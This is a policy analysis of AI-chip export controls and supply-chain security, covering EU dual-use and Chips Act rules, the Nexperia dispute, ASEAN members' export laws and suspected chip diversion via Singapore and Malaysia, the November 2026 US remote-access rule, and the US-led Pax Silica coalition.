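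A change to Article 17 itself could settle the matter. The Commission is evaluating the whole regulation and ran a public consultation from July to October 2026. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), it also asked in July to keep its power to amend the list for another five years. Neither step would move licensing decisions away from national governments.

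### The Chips Act's targets and emergency powers

The Chips Act, in force since September 2023, is meant to secure the supply of chips. It funds research and allows governments to subsidise types of factories that Europe does not yet have. It also sets up a two-stage system for anticipating and handling shortages.

In normal times, the Commission maps the supply chain and picks early warning signs, such as unusually long delivery times. National authorities watch for these signs and ask companies for information, which the companies may decline to give. Officials from the member states meet in the European Semiconductor Board to compare what they know.

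If a shortage becomes serious enough to disrupt critical sectors such as health, energy or defence, the Commission can ask the Council to declare a crisis for up to twelve months. The Council decides by qualified majority. The Commission can then use three further powers:

1. It can require chip companies to disclose their capacity, stocks and production problems.
2. It can order some factories to make chips for critical sectors before they serve other customers. This applies only to companies that accepted the condition in return for special status or public support.
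3. It can buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to.

These powers cover only the European part of the supply chain. A priority order could require a subsidised factory in Dresden to produce chips for hospital equipment, but the EU cannot send such an order to TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea. Europe makes hardly any AI chips, so the crisis powers would be of little use for them.

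To reduce this dependence, the EU hoped to make 20 per cent of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach this target. Its share was 9.8 per cent in 2022, and the Commission forecast that it would reach only 11.7 per cent in 2030. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled €4.5 billion of the €86 billion that the act was supposed to bring in by 2030. Governments and companies were to provide the rest, and the Commission had no authority to coordinate their investments. By comparison, the world's largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023.

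The plan also relied heavily on a few large projects. Intel had promised a €30 billion factory complex in Magdeburg, Germany, which would have made some of the most advanced chips in Europe, but cancelled it in July 2025. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), by AENEAS, an association of European electronics companies and research institutes, credits the act with helping to bring in more than €52 billion of public and private investment. However, much of that money pays for factories that make older kinds of chip for cars and industry.

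On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Chips Act 2.0, which would repeal and replace the 2023 act. The proposal gives more attention to AI chips and aims to improve what governments know about supply chains and how they prepare for crises, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*. Parliament debated the plan on 16 June as part of a larger technology package, but the proposal cannot become law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

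### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes more than 100 billion diodes, transistors and other simple chips a year, many of which cost only a few cents. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. It makes many of its wafers in Hamburg, but before the dispute it sent about 70 per cent of its European output to Dongguan in southern China for cutting, packaging and testing.

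In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid similar restrictions. On 29 September the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, including Nexperia.

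The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. It allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year, including any transfer of production or technology out of Europe. He said he had acted because of serious management failings, not American pressure. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives and gave an administrator control of almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia.

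China replied on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors to export finished chips. Carmakers had few alternatives because they have to test even a cheap new part before using it. Honda cut production in North America, and Volkswagen and other European manufacturers warned that they might have to stop assembly lines. The Chinese unit then told its staff to ignore orders from headquarters in Nijmegen. On 26 October, headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit had not paid for them.

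Talks between the United States and China brought the first real relief. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year, and China began to exempt some Nexperia chips from the export ban. Šefčovič, who had been negotiating with China's commerce minister, announced on 8 November that China would also simplify exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November as a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, and the two halves of the company remained split after the dispute between the governments ended. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

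The Netherlands started the confrontation under its own law, without needing the consent of other member states whose factories would suffer much of the harm. German carmakers depended on the chips more than any Dutch company did. After China retaliated, the Commission negotiated for the whole EU and helped to widen the exemptions, but it had no power to withdraw the Dutch order or the American rule, and China wanted those withdrawals most.

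The Chips Act did not help much either. Officials discussed the shortage in the Semiconductor Board, but the Commission never asked the Council to declare a crisis. A declaration would have forced companies to reveal their stocks, which might have helped carmakers share the remaining chips. It would not have produced more chips, because Europe had the wafers but lacked the packaging plants. The episode is a poor guide to how the EU would handle a shortage of AI chips, where the scarce production steps are in Taiwan and South Korea, but it shows how far a member state can commit the others by acting alone.

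### Pax Silica and whether others could copy the EU

The European Commission signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, on the EU's behalf in June 2026. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes a general commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security and to coordinate better with trusted allies. The declaration is political, so it does not oblige the EU to list an item or any member state to refuse a licence. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), an industry newsletter. Separate Dutch and German membership makes practical sense because any promise about licensing would depend on the governments that issue the licences.

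Joining Pax Silica has not settled the EU's differences with the United States. The Commission signed three weeks after proposing a Chips Act meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers, and five months later it was protesting against the MATCH Act. Reiners argues that European governments want to protect themselves from Chinese pressure but do not share the American interest in holding back China's AI industry. The EU can cooperate on secure supplies under Pax Silica without accepting that American aim.

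Other groups of states would find it hard to copy the EU's system as a whole. The EU adopted its first common dual-use rules in the mid-1990s, after it had removed customs checks between its members. Weak controls in one country then undermined the controls of all the others, so each government had a reason to accept a common list. The EU also already had a court to enforce the list and an executive to update it. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have neither open borders with one another nor a common court, and the US Congress seems very unlikely to let an outside body write American export law. Even after three decades, the EU has not taken over licensing from its members and has no inspectors to check where a machine goes after the sale.

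Countries outside the EU can adopt some parts of the system more easily. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, adopted similar 500-series entries in December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. States worried about backfilling would benefit even more from the duty to consult before approving a sale that a partner has refused. If Japan and the Netherlands adopted this duty, Nikon could not take an order that the Dutch government had denied to ASML until the two governments had discussed it. They could do this by simple agreement, without a common court or a new organisation.

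## ASEAN's semiconductor framework and its members' export controls

Unlike the European Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) cannot make laws for its 11 members. These countries package and test many of the world's chips and host a growing number of data centres that run on American AI chips. In October 2025 they adopted a common plan for their chip industries, which aims to attract investment and leaves export controls to each government. Singapore and Malaysia have full licensing systems, while several poorer members have almost none. In November 2026 the United States imposed its own licence requirement on AI chips going to four ASEAN countries, after a long investigation into a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

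### What Southeast Asia does in the supply chain

ASEAN countries accounted for about 25 per cent of world chip exports in 2023, according to *ASEAN's Regional Ambitions for the Semiconductor Industry*, an analysis from the Singapore commentary site Fulcrum. Malaysia does around 13 per cent of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing. Singapore produces around 20 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment and also has wafer factories. Vietnam, the Philippines and Thailand mostly assemble and test chips or build electronics that use them.

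The export figure overstates the region's strength, because a chip that Malaysia only packages counts as a Malaysian export at its full value. Taiwan alone sent ASEAN countries almost $40 billion of chips and components in 2024, nearly 80 per cent of it to Singapore and Malaysia. Most of the region's work is also on ordinary chips. Its closest link to AI chip production is a high-bandwidth memory packaging plant that Micron began building in Singapore in January 2025.

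Southeast Asia matters more as a place where companies use AI chips than as a place that makes them. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its government has approved 117 projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Chips also pass through the region's ports and free-trade zones on their way elsewhere. No ASEAN member controls a chokepoint in AI chip production, so ASEAN could not cut off anyone's supply by refusing to make chips. But its members can see where many of the chips go, which outside governments cannot easily do without their help.

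ASEAN countries sell to both sides of the US-China dispute over chips. According to Fulcrum, they exported $42.2 billion of chips and components to China in 2023 and $15.1 billion to the United States. They also exported $6.4 billion of chipmaking equipment to China and $1.7 billion to the United States.

### The framework of October 2025

Economic ministers adopted the ASEAN Framework for Integrated Semiconductor Supply Chain (AFISS) while Malaysia held the ASEAN chair. According to *ASEAN Semiconductor Framework* (2025), a briefing from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, the framework contains about 30 voluntary initiatives for members, running up to 2045.

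In the text put forward for endorsement, ASEAN (2025) sets five objectives:

1. Connect the members' chip industries and markets more closely.
2. Make supply chains better able to absorb shocks, partly by finding more sources of raw materials.
3. Promote research and the transfer of technology.
4. Support small companies and train workers.
5. Deepen partnerships with the United States, Japan, India and "like-minded partners".

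The text presents the plan as a way to stay neutral between the United States and China, yet it names no Chinese partnership. The main partners it names are Japan for materials and machines, South Korea for chip manufacturing and the United States for advanced technology.

Most of the initiatives would help companies that make ordinary chips. For example, small firms could rent time in shared testing and packaging plants and use a common library of designs based on RISC-V, a free standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. Simpler customs procedures would let parts cross borders faster. One proposal would address a chokepoint that affects AI chips by expanding members' processing of gallium and germanium, which China now dominates.

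The framework suggests that members specialise. Penang in Malaysia could host a regional centre for advanced packaging, Ho Chi Minh City one for electronics manufacturing and Metro Manila one for chip design. Fulcrum proposes a fuller division of labour, with Singapore leading research on AI and quantum technology while Thailand and Vietnam concentrate on large-scale assembly. Neither proposal is binding, so Vietnam could still subsidise the same kind of packaging plant as Malaysia.

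The framework rests on "non-binding principles", and members can improve over time according to their technological level. ASEAN says that follow-up work would need a dedicated task force, and suggests its existing Focus Group on Global Value Chain as a model. It adds that members "might wish to" develop a plan of action and should review the framework regularly. The text sets no budget or deadline, and it is unclear whether members agreed on a plan of action during 2026. JETRO expected progress to vary with each government's priorities and advised Japanese companies to pick two or three member states and deal with them directly.

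The framework mentions export controls once, in a proposal for a regional industry association that could "unify input on export controls", among other subjects. The association would represent companies, and the framework contains no recommendation that governments control exports.

### Why ASEAN stops at investment

The ASEAN Charter, in force since December 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus and commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. If members cannot agree, their leaders may choose another way to decide, but the leaders also decide by consensus.

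ASEAN members can easily agree on an investment plan because it requires none of them to give anything up. An export control requires a government to refuse sales, and a common system for tracking chips would require it to open its customs and company records to its neighbours. Members would view such a requirement very differently, and any of them could object. Singapore depends on its reputation with American technology companies, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have close ties with China and hardly any chip industry to protect.

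The charter does allow some members to go ahead with an economic commitment while others wait, an approach known as "ASEAN minus X". All members must first agree to use it, so Laos could still block a scheme it would not have to join. Singapore and Malaysia could instead sign their own agreement outside ASEAN, where no other member would have a veto.

ASEAN's habits still allow some binding security commitments. In 1995 the ten countries of Southeast Asia signed the Bangkok Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the region and lets a member request a fact-finding mission to another member's territory. The treaty relies on the IAEA for routine checks, and most members had already accepted the agency's inspectors. None of them had nuclear weapons or earned money from making them, so they gave up little by signing. Data centres, by contrast, bring in a great deal of money, and there is no outside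 inspectorate to check them.

### Which members can control an export

National laws differ so much that a common licensing rule would have no common starting point.

| State | Main part in the chip supply chain | Export control law |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Equipment, wafer factories, re-export trade | Full system under a 2002 act |
| Malaysia | Packaging and testing, data centres | Full system under a 2010 act |
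| Philippines | Assembly and testing, some design | General act of 2015, introduced in stages |
| Vietnam | Assembly and testing, electronics | General decree of October 2025 |
| Thailand | Assembly, electronics, data centres | Act of 2019 on goods related to weapons of mass destruction |
| Indonesia | Minerals, data centres | No general law, only rules for particular goods |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Timor-Leste | Little | No general system |

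Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act and Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act both cover exports, goods in transit, brokers who arrange sales between other countries, and technology sent electronically. Both also have a catch-all clause for unlisted goods that may end up in weapons programmes. The two governments base their control lists largely on the EU's, which followed the Wassenaar Arrangement's list until 2025. The American entries for AI chips were never added to the Wassenaar list, so they did not enter Southeast Asian law through it.

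Singapore enforces export controls agreed by the supplier clubs, but says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's own export rules. A trader who ships servers in breach of an American licence may therefore have broken no Singaporean export rule. Singapore can still prosecute the trader for fraud if they lied to the supplier about the buyer.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. The chips were not on Malaysia's control list, so the ministry used the catch-all clause. Under this clause, a company that knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse an unlisted item must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. The ministry said it was also considering adding the chips to the list.

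The rule took effect immediately and needed no new legislation, but it applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. It does not require a permit to import them or govern who rents them once they are running in a Malaysian data centre. It also depends heavily on exporters to report their own suspicions, which a company that intends to break the rules will not do.

### The evidence of diversion

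Evidence that AI chips have reached China through Southeast Asia comes from trade statistics and criminal investigations. Epoch AI's $3 billion figure for Malaysia is based on trade data that cannot identify individual shipments. The criminal cases concern specific companies and people, but courts have tested few of the claims.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers in the case, which the government valued at about $390 million, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Officials suspected that the servers contained Nvidia chips and were trying to find out whether Malaysia was the final destination.

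The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres across the region. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped broker deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Neither government has published a figure for diverted chips.

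The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company that month and interviewed Huang. The US Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. However, they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

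Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

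On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. The department will normally refuse licences to sell them anything covered by American export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the order, points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was still examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

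Suspicions can persist after clean inspections because an inspector who finds every chip in its rack has shown only that nobody has moved it, and a Chinese company may still be renting it over the internet. Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) says data centres in Southeast Asia could legally supply computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until November 2026. The United States now disputes some of this. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the Commerce Department has made "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements.

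### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because the rule is interim, it could take effect on 19 November, before the department had collected public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. The rule has two main parts that concern Southeast Asia.

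One part covers renting computing power from data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites.

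The data centre itself needs a licence if it starts renting out that much computing power to such companies after the chips arrive. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so an online shop with a Chinese owner can keep using them.

The other part requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Johor with these chips without an individual licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover the rule on renting, so Amazon would still have to consider how much computing power Chinese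 customers used there.

The bureau described its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as a clarification of a requirement dating from 2023 (Quartz, 2026), so it was less of an extension than it first seemed. The guidance covered buyers of chips, whereas the November rule also covers companies that only rent computing power.

The announcement came as President Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the timing to pressure on the Commerce Department, which faced reports that it had ignored smuggling. The bureau warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status in the American export control system.

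### How the governments replied

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply but asked Washington to explain how licensing would work and what services the centres could offer third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry also began reviewing past shipments with customs and other agencies, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

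Johari also objected that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who had the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the minister asked the United States for the importers' names because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of who had bought the chips. This is surprising, since Malaysia had introduced a permit rule for the same chips 16 months earlier. But it is understandable, because the permit rule covers chips leaving the country, and customs codes put AI servers in the same category as many ordinary computers.

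Singapore's reply was more cautious. Its ministries said they were studying the rule and asking American officials how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained about information sharing, saying the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, the American company that supplied some of the servers.

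Both complaints have some merit. The United States asks these governments to enforce its rules, but American companies and agencies hold much of the evidence about who bought the chips. Still, neither government needed American permission to require its importers to register advanced chips.

The governments replied individually, and there is no sign of a joint ASEAN answer, although four of the five countries on the list are members. The members' positions differ. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and would like an exemption for trusted companies. Malaysia wants to keep Chinese and other non-American investors. The Philippines, also in Pax Silica, is not on the list and could attract some of the data centres that its neighbours lose.

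### What ASEAN could add

ASEAN would be most useful for tracking chips, and could start with its customs codes. Members share an eight-digit tariff classification, which is more detailed than the six-digit codes used worldwide. They could add separate codes for AI processors and the servers that contain them. They already exchange some customs documents electronically through the ASEAN Single Window. If Singapore recorded 1,000 AI servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia recorded 700 arriving, officials would know to look for the other 300. These measures would give Malaysia much of the record that Johari said it lacked, though they would not catch a trader who described the servers falsely in both countries.

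Common licensing rules would be harder. Members could most easily agree on a list by adopting the entries the EU has added since 2025, because Singapore and Malaysia already follow the EU's format. These entries apply to all destinations, so ASEAN governments could adopt them without singling out China. Members could also copy the EU's duty to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. But only Singapore and Malaysia could implement such rules quickly. If the others lagged, traders could move to Thailand or Indonesia, and the stricter countries would lose business without keeping many chips out of China.

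The joint American and Singaporean inspection of Megaspeed is a precedent for shared end-user checks. Singapore and Malaysia would be well suited to such checks, because companies registered in Singapore own data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and neither government can see the whole business alone. A joint team could compare the owner's purchase records in Singapore with the machines in Johor. To check remote use, it would also have to examine customer contracts and computing logs. Data centre operators would resist that unless the inspectors could protect their customers' secrets, a problem that chemical inspectors spent years solving.

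ASEAN's least demanding option would be to submit a joint comment on the American rule by 19 January, asking for easier licensing in countries that register their chips and allow inspections. The request is reasonable because the bureau's summary lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion but no reward for those that prevent it. It would carry more weight from four governments than from one, since the United States also wants the region to build on American rather than Chinese technology.

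The main obstacle is that ASEAN's members compete for the same data centres. Each government gains if its neighbours enforce the rules strictly while it is slightly more lenient, and each can hope for a better deal by negotiating with Washington alone. China also buys more of the region's chips than the United States does, and a scheme that looked designed to serve American policy could put those sales at risk. Some experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) still see the American rule as an opportunity to tighten oversight. An agreement between Singapore and Malaysia to do so by registering chips and sharing records looks achievable, because both have the necessary laws and the most investment to lose. A common ASEAN licensing system seems unlikely to work, at least while half the members have little to license.

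## Pax Silica and the US-led coalition

Since 2022 the United States has tried several ways of getting other governments to follow its policy on AI chips. It reached a private understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking machines in 2023. In January 2025 it announced a rule that would have rationed AI chips by country, then abandoned it four months later. Its main effort now is Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. The coalition has grown to 24 countries and the European Union, which together hold most of the chokepoints in chip production. So far members have signed only political declarations, with no control list and no means of checking what members do.

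### The 2023 understanding with Japan and the Netherlands

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chipmaking machines to China. American toolmakers lost sales at once, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply many of the same factories. Washington therefore pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt controls too, and officials from the three countries reached an understanding on 27 January 2023. They did not publish a text or set up a committee, and each government chose which machines to list and when its controls would start.

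Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023. They cover 23 types of equipment, including lithography machines and machines that clean, coat and etch wafers. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, but not for China. The Dutch order followed in September.

The United States later rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for acting. In December 2024 it applied the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking machines built abroad for Chinese factories, but exempted both countries and some other allies. It did not exempt machines from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. Japan and the Netherlands therefore kept the right to license these sales themselves. The MATCH Act, the bill that Dutch ministers oppose, would take that right away from allies whose controls fall short of American ones.

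### Rationing chips by country

The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers by their access to AI chips. Buyers in the top tier, which comprised the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could have bought chips with few limits. The bottom tier, which comprised China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, would have received none.

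Every other country would have had an allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A buyer could have ordered up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the country's allowance. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could have doubled its country's allowance. Large cloud companies could have applied for separate approval if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in top-tier countries.

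The tiers caused resentment among countries the United States wanted as partners. Ten EU members were in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, despite the EU's single market. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* reports that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

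In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a possible replacement, a plan to license AI chips going to most of the world, with stricter conditions for larger orders. According to press accounts, the largest projects would have required commitments from the buyer's government, possibly including investment in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March.

Neither plan gave other governments a vote, though allied governments could bargain for better treatment. American officials alone would have set the thresholds and decided which countries qualified, and they could have changed both at any time.

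### What Pax Silica's members promise

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica at a meeting on 12 December 2025. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members describe a shared interest in reliable supplies of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres, software and AI models. They say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect private investment from overcapacity and dumping. These phrases plainly refer to China, which the declaration does not name.

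Most of the declaration is about securing supply. The members "recognize", "believe", "seek" and "encourage", but they don't commit to any specific action by a set date. They say they will "endeavor" to provide trusted partners with the full range of AI technology. They also note the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, and the word "respective" leaves each government with its own export controls. The declaration doesn't set up a secretariat, voting, inspections or a procedure for expelling members that don't follow it.

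Members may get easier access to American technology. According to the Atlantic Council, signatories will receive "concierge" services to help them buy American AI products. However, foreign companies appear ineligible to join the consortia that will sell packages of such products under a separate Commerce Department programme. A Japanese or Korean company hoping to sell its own equipment through the coalition would benefit less than a government that only wanted to buy.

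### From seven signatories to twenty-five

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, by the American think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council counts eleven at launch, but that count seems to include India, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, which signed later.

The largest expansion came at the second summit, in Washington in June 2026. According to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, the European Union joined, as did three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

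The new members suit some of the coalition's aims better than others. Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals, and Panama has its canal. But Kazakhstan belongs to a customs union with Russia, so a government worried about diversion would hesitate to send it advanced chips. The Netherlands, which had earlier declined to sign, was the most important addition because of ASML. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed in the same week that his government was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act.

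At the summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI "opportunity", and the two lists of signatories are easy to confuse. The coalition now has three texts.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Reliable supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and digital infrastructure |
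| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 at signing | Protecting technology and infrastructure |

In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI statement. ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Countries that joined China's competing framework would probably have to leave the American one. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that each country had the right to choose its partners according to its own needs.

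The letter would have added a condition that the signatories had not accepted when they joined. It would also have made the coalition less useful for sharing access, since many of the countries that most need AI chips want to deal with both the United States and China. Requiring a firm choice between the two makes more sense for countries that produce chips, because a member that passed restricted technology to China could undo the other members' controls.

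### Money announced and money committed

On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped private and state investors would add more, and said it would work with Congress to allocate the money. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small site that follows federal agencies, could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

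Outside investors might contribute far more. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates as proposed investors. According to the Atlantic Council, at least three coalition members have made commitments through their sovereign wealth funds. But Bean writes that the fund has yet to announce clear investments, and urges it to do so before the coalition's first anniversary.

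The second American project is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. On 12 August the State Department invited bids to build it and closed applications eight days later. Shippers would attach a tamper-evident digital record to each consignment. The system would compare that record with customs declarations and shipping documents, use AI to estimate the risk, and let cargo that passed go through faster. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) cites media accounts that the system would verify the origin, custody and compliance status of semiconductors, minerals and AI equipment.

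The department allowed for up to three awards of at most $50 million each, and described its own proposed commitment as up to $50 million for both the pilot and its possible expansion. The official listing gave the total funding as zero. In September the US embassy in Panama said that the project was under evaluation, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award. (Bean's figure of $50 billion for the project appears to be a slip.)

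If this works, it would be the coalition's first tool for tracking chips. Bean expects the data to help enforce export controls, and reports that a second phase would include India and Indonesia. Indonesia would be the more useful test, because the United States already suspects diversion there. Panama is an unlikely place to find smuggled AI servers, which are valuable enough to travel mostly by air. The system would also stop tracking a server once it reached its declared address, and could not show who rented it afterwards.

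The Philippines, another member, has offered land on the island of Luzon for an industrial hub that would package chips, process minerals and host AI-assisted factories. Bean writes that companies still need to finalise their part in it. The plan has also met strong local opposition. In *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, Maxwell (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the hub, which would be about the size of 3,000 football fields.

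### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg gathered some of the members in San Francisco to sign a second, more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's announcement, as relayed in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), listed ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. India, Singapore and the Emirates had all objected to their place in the tier rule.

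The signatories agree to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials, know-how and the means of production. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile party could bring a large military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power grids, communications networks and the digital systems that run them.

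The part about economic leverage goes well beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members control items because of their military uses. A government could use it to justify keeping a chipmaking machine from a commercial rival. But the definition is too general for a licensing officer to apply. The EU's lithography entry, by contrast, specifies the wavelength, feature size and alignment error at which a machine is covered. The San Francisco signatories have agreed on reasons for protecting a technology, but would still have to agree on which machines and chips those reasons cover.

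The declaration proposes five working groups:

1. Policies that encourage innovation.
2. The use of advanced AI in important industries.
3. Cooperation across the AI supply chain.
4. Secure industrial sites and supply chain hubs.
5. The security and resilience of AI technology.

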